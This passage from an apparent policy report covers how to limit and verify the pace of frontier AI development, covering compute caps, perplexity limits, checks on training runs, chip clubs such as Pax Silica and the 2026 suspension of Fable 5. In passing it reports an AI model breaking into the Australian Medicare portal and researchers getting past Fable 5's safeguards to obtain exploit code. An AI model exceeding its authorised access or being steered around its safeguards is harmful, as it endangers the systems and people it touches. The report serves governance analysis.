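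Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. The factor of 6 comes from the roughly two operations per parameter needed to process each token, plus about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25 for systemic risk. Doubling both numbers quadruples the total to 2.4 × 10^25, which exceeds the threshold.

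An inspector can also estimate compute from the hardware:

C = number of chips × operations per second at full speed × share of full speed achieved × seconds

If 10,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations per second and run at 40% of that rate, they perform about 10^25 operations in 30 days. Each formula is a check on the other, because the first relies on what the developer declares about the model and the second on equipment that an inspector can count.

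A fixed cap on training compute becomes weaker as developers find more efficient training methods. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a cap of 10^25 operations would block a capability that takes 10^26 today for only about 15 months. A regulator could lower the cap every year, but would have to guess how fast methods were improving, and laboratories have commercial reasons to keep their best methods secret.

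Recent figures from Anthropic suggest that limits on the size of each training run may already miss some frontier models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 operations. Outsiders had usually estimated more. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which is an argument for capping a company's total research compute instead.

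The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, proposed a draft treaty in November 2025. It would cap training runs at 10^24 operations and ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. The research ban would be much harder to enforce than the cap, because a few people can start work on a new training method with a small experiment.

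### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring what a model has learned instead of what went into it. He proposed industry-wide limits with perplexity as the shared metric, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. If the model gives probability p₁ to the first token that actually occurs, p₂ to the second and so on up to T tokens, the formula is:

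perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T)

Suppose a text has four tokens, and a model gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Its perplexity is 4, so on average it is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, the lowest possible value.

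According to 凤凰网, OpenAI reports a perplexity of 0.99 for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 0.91 for GPT-4 in 2023, 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.73 for a model it has not released. Perplexity as usually defined cannot be below 1, so these numbers may be its logarithm, which researchers call loss. If they are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for Astra.

For pacing, the recent speed-up matters more than the units. The figure fell by less than 0.10 from 2022 to the end of 2025, and by more than that in 2026 alone. Altman considers the figure the closest thing to a model's IQ, but nobody knows what a given score will mean in practice. OpenAI's chart has only a question mark for scores between 0.68 and 0.70, and Pachocki admitted that OpenAI may not yet be testing for the abilities that would appear in that range.

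Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key*, reports that the proposal came as many people in the industry were alarmed by a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a report on AI speeding up AI research. Four days after Altman and Brockman endorsed it, Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but raised three objections:

- Perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. It measures what a model learns from predicting text, whereas many of the skills that make an agent useful or dangerous come from later training.
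- It is easy to game. Companies normally want a good score on a test, but a company close to a limit would want a bad one, and a bad score is easier to produce.
- It would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. A company that reached the limit on prediction could continue to improve its model this way.

Kaplan works for OpenAI's main competitor, but these objections do not depend on who raises them. The last objection is the most serious for a safety agreement because developers could respond to a limit by doing more of the training that produces autonomous agents.

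Comparing the perplexity of different companies' models is also difficult in practice, because laboratories divide text into tokens differently. A fair comparison has to be made per character or per byte, on text that none of the laboratories trained on. An institution they all trusted would have to choose that text, keep it secret and run the models on it. Perplexity could then serve as an early warning alongside tests of specific dangers, but it is too narrow to be the only limit.

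### Five ways to check

A limit between rival states needs checks that work without trust. There are five main methods, none of which is enough on its own.

| Method | What it can detect | What it reveals to a rival | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Stocks of chips large enough for a forbidden training run | How much compute a country has, and where | Manufacturers have sales data, but there is no international register |
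| Data-centre inspection | Undeclared sites, and chips that do not match the declaration | Layout and weak points of sites that could be military targets | Satellite monitoring works for large sites; on-site inspection for AI is untried between rivals |
| Power and network monitoring | Whether a site is running a large training job | When a company trains its models and how busy its services are | Meters are available; telling types of work apart reliably is still a research problem |
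| Checks on declared training runs | False statements about a model's size, data or compute | Data, code and weights, unless both sides trust the equipment used | Researchers have tested parts of the method on small models |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Hidden sites, secret projects and false records | Possibly trade secrets, and the identity of sources | Both are in use, but legal protection is uneven |

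#### Chip records

A register would list the serial number, owner and location of every advanced chip. It is feasible because only a few companies make such chips, but it would have to be very complete. If a country has a million chips and 1% are unregistered, those 10,000 chips could perform a training run of 10^25 operations in a month. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024. A register would also need China's cooperation to cover the chips that Huawei makes.

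A trusted server can help confirm a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software of this kind, which customers could choose to install. The Chip Security Act, one of the three bills Amodei supports, would require location checks on exported chips.

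China may see such a feature as surveillance. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over fears that chips sold to China could be tracked or switched off remotely. A feature that only American companies control is unlikely to be acceptable to both sides. The two countries would need to examine the design together or develop a separate device.

#### Data-centre inspection

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment and power lines. Epoch AI already uses satellite images and building permits to estimate the capacity of the biggest ones. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, a site with a million chips draws about 1.4 gigawatts, as much as a large power station produces, so it is hard to hide. A site with 10,000 chips, which an agreement might also need to cover, draws only about 14 megawatts and could look like an ordinary data centre in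 satellite images.

Inspectors could visit declared sites to count chips and check their serial numbers against the register, without needing access to the software. But the visits would reveal how a rival builds and protects its data centres, which would help anyone planning sabotage. The parties could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance which rooms inspectors may enter and what equipment they may bring.

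#### Power and network monitoring

Inspectors who know that a site has 10,000 chips still need to know what the chips are doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step and constantly exchange results. When a company runs a model for customers, small groups of chips answer separate requests, and demand changes with the time of day. Meters on the power supply and the network can detect these differences without reading the data.

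Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from serving customers, because the model spends much of its training time generating answers too. If a limit on perplexity pushed companies towards reinforcement learning, as Kaplan's third objection suggests, it would also push them towards the training that is hardest to identify with meters.

A meter could keep its detailed readings sealed and report only whether the site had exceeded the limit. This would protect commercial secrets, but both sides would need to be sure that the device did nothing else.

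#### Checks on declared training runs

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes how an inspector could check a developer's account of a training run. The developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals and records a digital fingerprint of each, so that it cannot change them later. The inspector picks some intervals at random, repeats the training from one copy to the next, and compares each result with the copy the developer saved.

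The inspector can check the run by repeating a random sample of it. If a developer divides the run into 1,000 segments and falsifies 50, repeating 60 segments at random gives a better than 95% chance of finding at least one false segment and takes 6% of the original compute. This is still expensive for a frontier model, and the inspector has to allow for small differences when chips repeat the same calculation.

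The check also requires access to the training data and weights, which are a laboratory's most valuable secrets. The two sides could build a secure facility where the inspector learns only whether the segments match. The check covers only runs that the developer declares, so inspectors also have to compare the declarations with the hardware's recorded use. A run of 6 × 10^24 operations should occupy the 10,000 chips in the earlier example for about 17 days. If the meters recorded 30 days of training, the developer would have to explain the other 13.

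#### Whistleblowers and intelligence

Some of the many people who work on a frontier model would know about a secret training run. The EU's AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025, and a California law protects employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks. These measures are of limited use between rivals, because an engineer in China or the United States who told the other country's inspectors about a secret project could be prosecuted for espionage. An agreement would have to require each country to let staff speak to inspectors about specified matters.

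Intelligence services can look for undeclared projects. But a government may be unable to prove an accusation without exposing its source, and a rival can dismiss an unproven accusation as propaganda.

#### How much checking is enough

Mauricio Baker and co-authors at the think tank RAND concluded in 2025 that states could eventually combine security features in chips, monitoring devices and reports from staff to check compliance. They found that engineers had not yet built many of the necessary devices or tested them against determined attempts to cheat. An agreement signed today would therefore have to begin with chip records, satellites and intelligence, and add more intrusive checks later.

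Imperfect checks can be enough. In the payoff example, a reward of 15 keeps mutual care stable as long as inspectors catch more than a third of cheats. If three methods each had a 50% chance of detecting a secret run and their failures were independent, at least one would detect it 87.5% of the time. Speed may matter more than certainty, because an inspection that uncovers a violation after six months is of little use if the violator gains an insurmountable lead in three.

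Chip records and meters are suited to checking a cap on compute, but they cannot show whether a company is using a new model to help build the next one. Checking Amodei's waiting period therefore requires evaluators with access to the company's internal records. Checking a capability limit requires letting someone run the model. American companies might give an American evaluator both kinds of access, but neither the United States nor China is likely to give the other such access soon. A first agreement between the two would probably have to limit compute, despite the weaknesses of that measure.

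### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" and a channel to communicate about serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two sides were due to meet for the dialogue by November. It was not clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

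If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, as OpenAI's model broke into the Australian Medicare portal, Washington could use the channel to quickly tell Beijing that this was an accident and not an attack. But the announcement did not commit Washington to do so, and the company might not have discovered the break-in yet. The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it does not limit development or verify anything.

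Trump travelled to China again on 18 November, when Asia-Pacific leaders were meeting in Shenzhen, according to *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* (McFaul, 2026). It remains unclear whether the dialogue met by its November deadline or whether the Shenzhen meeting produced anything on AI. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei praised the White House's steps with China, citing the September announcement.

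China's reaction to Amodei's first essay shows how difficult it would be to negotiate a limit on pace. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation on pacing while openly trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

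These critics have commercial and national interests, but the problem they identify is real. A promise to slow down is worth little to the country that is behind if its rival also intends to keep it behind. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib proposes that the United States threaten to throttle trade to obtain a deal that binds both sides. The threat might get China to negotiate, but it might also strengthen the Chinese belief that pacing is a form of containment.

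### Who should slow down first

One position is that nobody should slow down before there is a verified agreement. According to Scientific American, Anthropic has argued that a global pause would work only if the leading laboratories all took part and could credibly show that they had slowed. The company pointed to the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Waiting for an agreement avoids giving a rival an advantage, but the technology needed to verify one could take years to develop, which would be too late if Amodei is right about the next 6 to 12 months.

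Others think the United States is far enough ahead to slow down alone. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei considers the American lead large enough to allow reasonable precautions. The size of the lead depends on how it is measured. By one measure, the best open-weight Chinese model was 93 days behind in early December. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would cause a delay of 126 days, which could eliminate that entire lead if Chinese laboratories kept their pace.

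Chinese developers might not be able to keep up their pace. They have about one-seventh of American compute, and if they rely on distillation, slower progress in the United States would slow them too. A short unilateral wait is therefore less risky than the comparison suggests. It would also give regulators experience of enforcing a limit before they had to negotiate one with China.

Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than any American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and convince China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing. The plan follows from his view of the danger but requires the US government to give up some of its lead before it knows what China will do. The White House has shown no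 sign of accepting that.

Opponents of any slowdown emphasise the harm it would do. Trump has promised not to "stifle" AI. Delay does harm people, and Amodei notes that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. Many opponents also fear that China would take the lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models would become military dominance, and why Americans should expect to control an AI powerful enough to make every other advantage irrelevant. These questions weaken the case for racing, though they do not show that falling behind would be safe.

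It is also unclear whether companies should set the pace at all. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about technology, shares Karpf's distrust of Anthropic's motives, and told Scientific American that he thought the company's call was not genuine and that Amodei wanted to continue "full speed ahead". The dispute over perplexity adds to the concern, because a measure can favour one company's way of building models over another's. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products could also break competition law, even if safety is the reason.

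A public agency could set the limits instead, using data that the companies must provide. Amodei's proposal already lets an agency lengthen the waiting period. Governments may struggle with this role because, as Leicht and Singer (2026) observe in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, AI capabilities are moving faster than most institutions can follow. But an agency could choose a secret test text, inspect chip records or check that a company has waited 60 days without building frontier models itself. It would need legal authority and enough technical staff, and the White House accord provides neither.

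## Access to chips, models and income as an inducement

A limit on the pace of AI development offers little to a government with no frontier developer, and a government whose developers are behind may see it as a trap, as Chinese critics saw Amodei's plan. The countries that control chips and models could give both groups a reason to accept a rule by offering access only to those that do.

### How a club holds together

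The economist William Nordhaus worked out the logic of such an offer for climate policy in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Each country is tempted to leave emission cuts to the rest. In Nordhaus's club, members adopt a minimum price for carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff on everything they import from outsiders. A country does better by joining when:

P + B > C

Here P is the penalty the country avoids by joining, B is any benefit the club reserves for members, and C is the cost of following the rule. Nordhaus relied mainly on P.

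Suppose a country exports goods worth $200 billion a year to club members, who impose a 3% tariff on outsiders. Staying out costs it up to $6 billion a year, so it would join if the carbon price cost it $4 billion but not if it cost $10 billion. The penalty also depends on who has already joined, so a club needs some large markets from the start. If only a quarter of those exports went to members, the tariff would cost $1.5 billion and the country would stay out in both cases.

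Nordhaus simulated 15 regions of the world, with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs of up to 10%. Without a tariff, no club with a meaningful carbon price was stable. At the lowest prices, a tariff of a few percent brought in all or nearly all regions. At $100, even the highest tariffs could not keep every region in the club. A moderate penalty can support a rule only when the burden of following it is small, so an AI club would find it easier to require incident reports than a long pause.

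Nordhaus also wanted trade law to forbid retaliation, a protection an AI club would lack. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. China answered in October with broad controls on rare earths, which manufacturers of chips and many other products need. In November the two governments suspended both measures for a year.

### What a club can withhold

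AI goods differ in how easily a supplier can refuse them, and in whether it can take them back.

| Good | Can suppliers refuse it? | Can they withdraw it later? | How outsiders get around a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines | Yes, because few companies make them | Partly, by refusing parts and maintenance | Older machines, domestic substitutes |
| Chips | Yes | No, unless the chips have a remote switch | Smuggling, domestic chips |
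| Cloud computing | Yes | Yes, within hours | Renting through a front company |
| Hosted models | Yes | Yes, within hours | False accounts, distillation |
| Published weights | No | No | Downloading them |
| Ideas | Only while they stay secret | No | Research papers, staff who change jobs |

Chips are a stronger inducement than models. A country shut out of the best American models can download a Chinese one and, for most purposes, lose only a few months of progress. But it still needs chips to run the model for millions of people, and Huawei makes far too few to replace Nvidia.

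### American chip controls and exports

The United States has required licences to export advanced chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have come close to creating a worldwide club for access to chips. Eighteen allies would have been able to buy chips freely, while China, Russia and about twenty other countries could have bought almost none. Other countries would have faced caps, which the United States would raise for governments and companies that met its security standards. The rule also covered the weights of the strongest closed models. The Trump administration decided not to enforce it, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown.

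The US government has since negotiated over particular countries and chips. Until January 2026, the Commerce Department presumed it would refuse applications to sell China chips about as powerful as Nvidia's H200. It then began to review them case by case, though the change did not cover Nvidia's more powerful chips. Laboratories in the United States have to test the chips first, and buyers have to show that they can prevent military use. President Trump also wanted the government to receive 25% of the revenue. None of these conditions concerns how carefully the buyer develops its own models.

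The American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered in July 2025, tries to persuade foreign customers to buy American AI. Groups of companies offer them a complete package of chips, data systems, models, security and applications, and the US government supports selected packages with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. Buyers get a working system sooner than they could build one, and the United States gets customers who would find it expensive to switch to Chinese suppliers.

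### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, the American initiative on AI supply chains, looks more like a club. Reports of its size differ because they count signatures on three different documents.

| Document | Date | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | 7 at the launch, 25 by August 2026 |
| AI Opportunity Statement | June 2026 | 35 |
| San Francisco Declaration | 15 November 2026 | 10 |

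The first two rows come from a timeline by the think tank ITIF (2026). Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, which matches ITIF's 25 if ITIF included the EU and left out Taiwan. For the November document, the State Department's release, carried by Targeted News Service, gives the United States "and nine Pax Silica participants". Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) names the nine as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom.

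All seven founders are among the ten. The Netherlands and Taiwan are not, although ASML and TSMC give them some of the strongest control over the chip supply. The ten can therefore discuss protecting technology, but they could not cut off access to the supply chain by themselves.

The San Francisco Declaration proposes five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs and technology security. It imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The benefits are vague. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much Congress had approved or the department had spent. *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (IANS, 2026) also reports $50 million in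 assistance, a training programme with Stanford University and a "Pax Pass" to help valuable AI goods move between members.

In Nordhaus's terms, Pax Silica has a small B, an undefined P and almost no C. Its members do not have to test models, report incidents or limit anything. Washington does want to make allegiance a condition. In August the State Department prepared a letter telling the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement to choose between the American coalition and Beijing's framework, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026). Meeting that condition would not make any model safer, and it could be expensive for a country that trades heavily with China.

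Chinese state media take the same view of the group's purpose. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) calls it "an exclusive small circle" that blockades the AI supply chain. "Blockade" exaggerates what the declaration does, but according to Carnegie Endowment (2026), some Indian commentators also expected a club whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply. Membership can also reduce a government's support at home. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a planned hub the size of about 3,000 football fields.

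### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

In June 2026, America's allies learned how quickly a supplier can withdraw a hosted model. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to selected partners for cyberdefence. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic employees in the United States, could use either model.

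Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained what had prompted the order. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reported that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do as much when tested on the same tasks. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if the result is correct, the order kept foreigners from using a capability they could get from a Chinese model.

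On 26 June the department let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. It lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. The restriction therefore lasted 18 days, which Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) rounds to two weeks and Tech Brew's *Anthropic's top models are back* rounds to three. *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), from the trade database Global Trade Alert, confirms both dates.

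The legal basis was new, because the department had long held, as Mayer Brown points out, that using software over the internet without receiving its code was not an export. Three official opinions to that effect were still on its website, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department the power it lacked. The department relied partly on a provision about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, yet applied the order to all foreigners. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued. Although the controls have ended, the claimed power remains in place for the next model unless a court or Congress decides otherwise.

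Allies were not exempt. British customers lost access with everyone else, although Britain's AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch and Britain was a founder of Pax Silica. To restore access to the models, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access for testing, faster warnings about failed safeguards and computing power for research. It made no comparable promise to any other government.

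### What the allies concluded at Evian

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while the models were still off. Fortune (2026) reported that Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, had already said the episode showed the danger of relying on a few American providers. At the opening dinner, several delegations raised a "trusted partners" scheme with Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*. Approved countries or companies would keep access to the most advanced models and use them to strengthen their cyberdefences.

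President Macron welcomed the American recognition that frontier models could be dangerous, but called the order "strictly nationalist" (Newsday, 2026). He argued that nobody would buy American AI that could become unavailable at any moment. He expected progress on access within weeks, according to *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (Stargardter, 2026). He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed.

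In their joint statement, the leaders asked officials to study how frontier AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, but did not set up the scheme. Nine days later, the Commerce Department exempted trusted partners. The organisations Anthropic named as regaining access to Mythos 5 were American operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. Anthropic said it was still working with the government to include international partners.

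For a government deciding whether to join a club, the risk of losing access changes the sum. Suppose access is worth V while it lasts and L if the supplier cuts it off, which happens with probability p. Following the rule costs C, and staying outside with other suppliers is worth A. Joining pays when:

(1 − p)V + pL − C > A

If V is 100, C is 20 and A is 60, a country that is sure of its supplier gains 20 by joining. But L may be only 40, because a country that has built its hospitals' software on one model cannot replace it quickly. Joining is then worthwhile only if the country thinks the chance of a cut-off is below one in three. If open-weight models improve and raise both A and L by 15, the chance has to be below one in nine. The 18 days in June probably raised many governments' estimates of p, the chance of a cut-off, and Chinese laboratories raise A with every release.

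A club needs to be able to exclude members that break its rules, so a supplier cannot promise never to cut anyone off. But it could promise to do so only for stated reasons, after notice and a hearing, with a short-term emergency power for real dangers. The Commerce Department's letter contained none of these protections, and Anthropic objected that the process was neither transparent nor fair.

### Access as a way to copy a model

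Suppliers also have reason to distrust customers, because a customer can distil a model by training another one on its answers. The copy can gain some of the original's skills for far less than they cost to develop, and may lack its safeguards.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models on its outputs. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would not be unusual for a busy programmer. Anthropic considers such campaigns a way around export controls, because they let Chinese laboratories benefit from American compute without having the chips.

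DeepSeek told the journal *Nature* in 2025 that it had not trained its R1 model on reasoning copied from OpenAI, though the web pages in its training data might include text written by OpenAI's models. Defenders of Chinese developers also note that distillation is a standard method, made popular by Google researchers in 2015, and that American companies use it to build small versions of their own models. Many people also find the American complaint about copying inconsistent, because American developers trained their models on books and websites mostly without the writers' consent.

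It is unclear from these numbers how much distillation helped. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.3% of a training text of 10 trillion tokens. But examples of good reasoning are most valuable in the later rounds of training, which use much less data. Neither side has published an experiment comparing a Chinese frontier model trained with and without such examples.

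A club's suppliers have to tell honest foreign customers from disguised competitors, which is difficult in practice. A company that could not verify nationality in June will struggle to sell to a Kenyan hospital while refusing a laboratory in Beijing that uses Kenyan accounts. Stricter identity checks and hiding a model's reasoning make copying harder, but they also make the service worse for the customers the club hopes to attract.

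### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (2024), by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe, proposes a club with a safety rule at its centre. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's offer in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology. Members would make three commitments:

- They regulate frontier AI at home to reduce its risks to public safety and global security.
- They share the benefits of safe AI, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out.
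- They coordinate to stop outsiders from undermining these aims, if necessary by withholding chips and cloud computing.

Each commitment makes the others easier to keep. Members can regulate their own companies with less fear that a laboratory elsewhere will overtake them, and outsiders have something to gain by accepting the rules. The United States and its allies could start such a club because together they control most of the advanced chip supply.

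Pax Silica includes part of O'Keefe's third commitment, a little of the second and none of the first. The US government would be the hardest member to recruit, since it would have to accept binding rules for its own laboratories before asking anyone else to. If the United States stayed out, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would still control essential steps in chipmaking, but they would be using that control against their most important military ally.

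Because China already suspects that other countries want to contain it, the offer would be credible only if any country that met the safety standard could join, including China. That would divide the club's supporters, many of whom want chip controls in order to keep China behind.

### Four things to share

In 2025, Claire Dennis, Sam Manning and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, distinguished three forms of benefit sharing: sharing resources such as compute, sharing access to AI systems, and sharing financial proceeds. Another form is help with skills and institutions, which governments put first in the UN consultation.

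| What a country receives | What it can do | What it still lacks | Danger of spreading harmful capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Run and adapt models under its own laws | Power, engineers, replacements after a few years | High for large clusters, because the supplier cannot recall them |
| Hosted access | Use the best models at once | Control, since the supplier can switch them off | Moderate; the supplier can refuse requests, but users may bypass safeguards |
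| Capacity | Train staff, build institutions, test foreign models | Strong models of its own, probably for years | Low |
| Cash | Decide for itself what to buy | A guaranteed place in the queue when chips are scarce | Low, though it can spend the money on compute |

Atoms for Peace shows the risk of offering chips as an inducement. Canada gave India a research reactor for peaceful purposes, and the United States supplied its heavy water. India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974. Chips are even more versatile than a reactor, because the same chips can be used to translate school books or search for software vulnerabilities.

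Suppliers can keep some control by limiting the number of chips they provide. At the speed assumed earlier, 1,000 chips would perform about 10^24 operations in a month, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. That is enough to run useful services and adapt existing models, but not to train a competitive frontier model quickly. Several countries could pool their chips, so a club would have to watch for large clusters. Even a small cluster can run a dangerous open-weight model that someone else has trained, so a limit that left a country with a useful number of chips would not prevent this.

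Hosted access spreads less capability, but Evian showed why a government might not want to depend on it. A supplier could place a copy of the model in a secure data centre in the recipient's country or in a neutral one, and agree on the conditions for switching it off. The weights would then be in more places where someone could steal them. That risk may be too great for Mythos 5, which is unusually good at breaking into computers, but worth taking for a model that strengthens cyberdefence only modestly, or that helps doctors and teachers.

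A country without a frontier developer would probably do best with a mixture of some chips for essential services, hosted access to stronger models, and enough trained people to test what it receives. Training alone is the safest form of help but the weakest inducement, because the country keeps the skills even if its government later leaves the group.

### The windfall clause

Cash could also come from AI companies. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposes that AI developers promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. The share would rise as a company's profits grew relative to world economic output, as in a progressive income tax.

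Suppose world output is $120 trillion a year. A company pays nothing on profits up to 0.1% of that, which is $120 billion. It pays 1% on profits between $120 billion and $1.2 trillion, and 20% on anything above. These rates are only an illustration. A company with a profit of $2.4 trillion would owe:

0.01 × $1,080 billion + 0.20 × $1,200 billion = $250.8 billion

That is about 10% of its profit. If the money were divided equally among the four billion people in the poorer half of the world, each would receive about $63 for the year.

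Few companies have ever made an annual profit of $120 billion, so the promise costs little today. A developer that sees a 1% chance of the $2.4 trillion profit would value its obligation at about $2.5 billion. A finance minister who assumes the same odds would value the payment at 63 cents per person. Because the payment is so unlikely, companies are willing to sign, but the clause gives a government little reason to accept a costly rule now. The minister would also have to trust that courts could still collect from a company that earned 2% of the world's output, and that the company had not moved the profit to a subsidiary that never signed.

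One advantage of the clause over sharing chips and models is that it doesn't spread capability. It could supplement an agreement by assuring poorer countries that they will not miss out if AI makes a few companies immensely rich.

### Whether outsiders join or build their own

The best precedent for a club is the 1987 Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer. Its members banned trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that stayed out, and in 1990 they set up a fund to pay poorer countries' costs of switching to substitutes. China joined in 1991, India joined in 1992, and every country in the United Nations eventually joined. However, the rule was fairly cheap to follow, and the members' companies already made the substitutes. A limit on frontier AI would cost the leading countries far more.

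Conditional access has also changed behaviour in AI. G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In late 2025 the United States allowed G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips under strict security conditions. The Emirates had money and electricity but could not get enough chips elsewhere, so the American offer was hard to refuse. The country was among the ten signatories in San Francisco a year later.

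Countries with more options are more likely to build an alternative, even if they are allies of the supplier. Europe depended on the satellite navigation system GPS, which the US military controls. The United States stopped deliberately degrading the civilian signal in 2000, but the EU still decided in 2002 to build its own system, Galileo, which began service in 2016. Even before experiencing a cut-off, European governments recognized that they could lose access. They have now experienced one in AI, and middle powers are discussing models of their own.

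So far the allies have both cooperated with Washington and supported their own developers. The EU signed the original Pax Silica Declaration on 25 June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026), when its citizens had been without Fable 5 for almost two weeks. In the same month France promised more money for its own developers. Doing both is sensible for a government that cannot replace American technology soon but doubts that it can always rely on it. It also makes exclusion less powerful over time, and the decline speeds up each time Washington excludes a country without warning.

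Access is hardest to use as an inducement with China. Export controls have kept Chinese compute far below the American level, but they have not made China accept any rule on how it develops AI, because the United States has not offered to lift them in exchange for one. The controls have also given Huawei a protected market. When the United States again allowed Nvidia to sell some chips to China in 2025, the Chinese internet regulator told large companies to stop buying one made especially for the Chinese market, according to the *Financial Times*. A government that has started to build a substitute may refuse access so that the substitute has customers. China is also offering other countries an alternative through open-weight models and its proposed World AI Cooperation Organisation.

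Offering access can therefore win more concessions from the Emirates or Kenya than from China, and more from any country today than in ten years. If a club of countries offered access now in exchange for safety rules that impose little burden, such as incident reporting and outside testing, many governments could accept. Washington has mostly used access to ask countries to distance themselves from China, which is a burden for them and does not change the models.

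## Building models jointly

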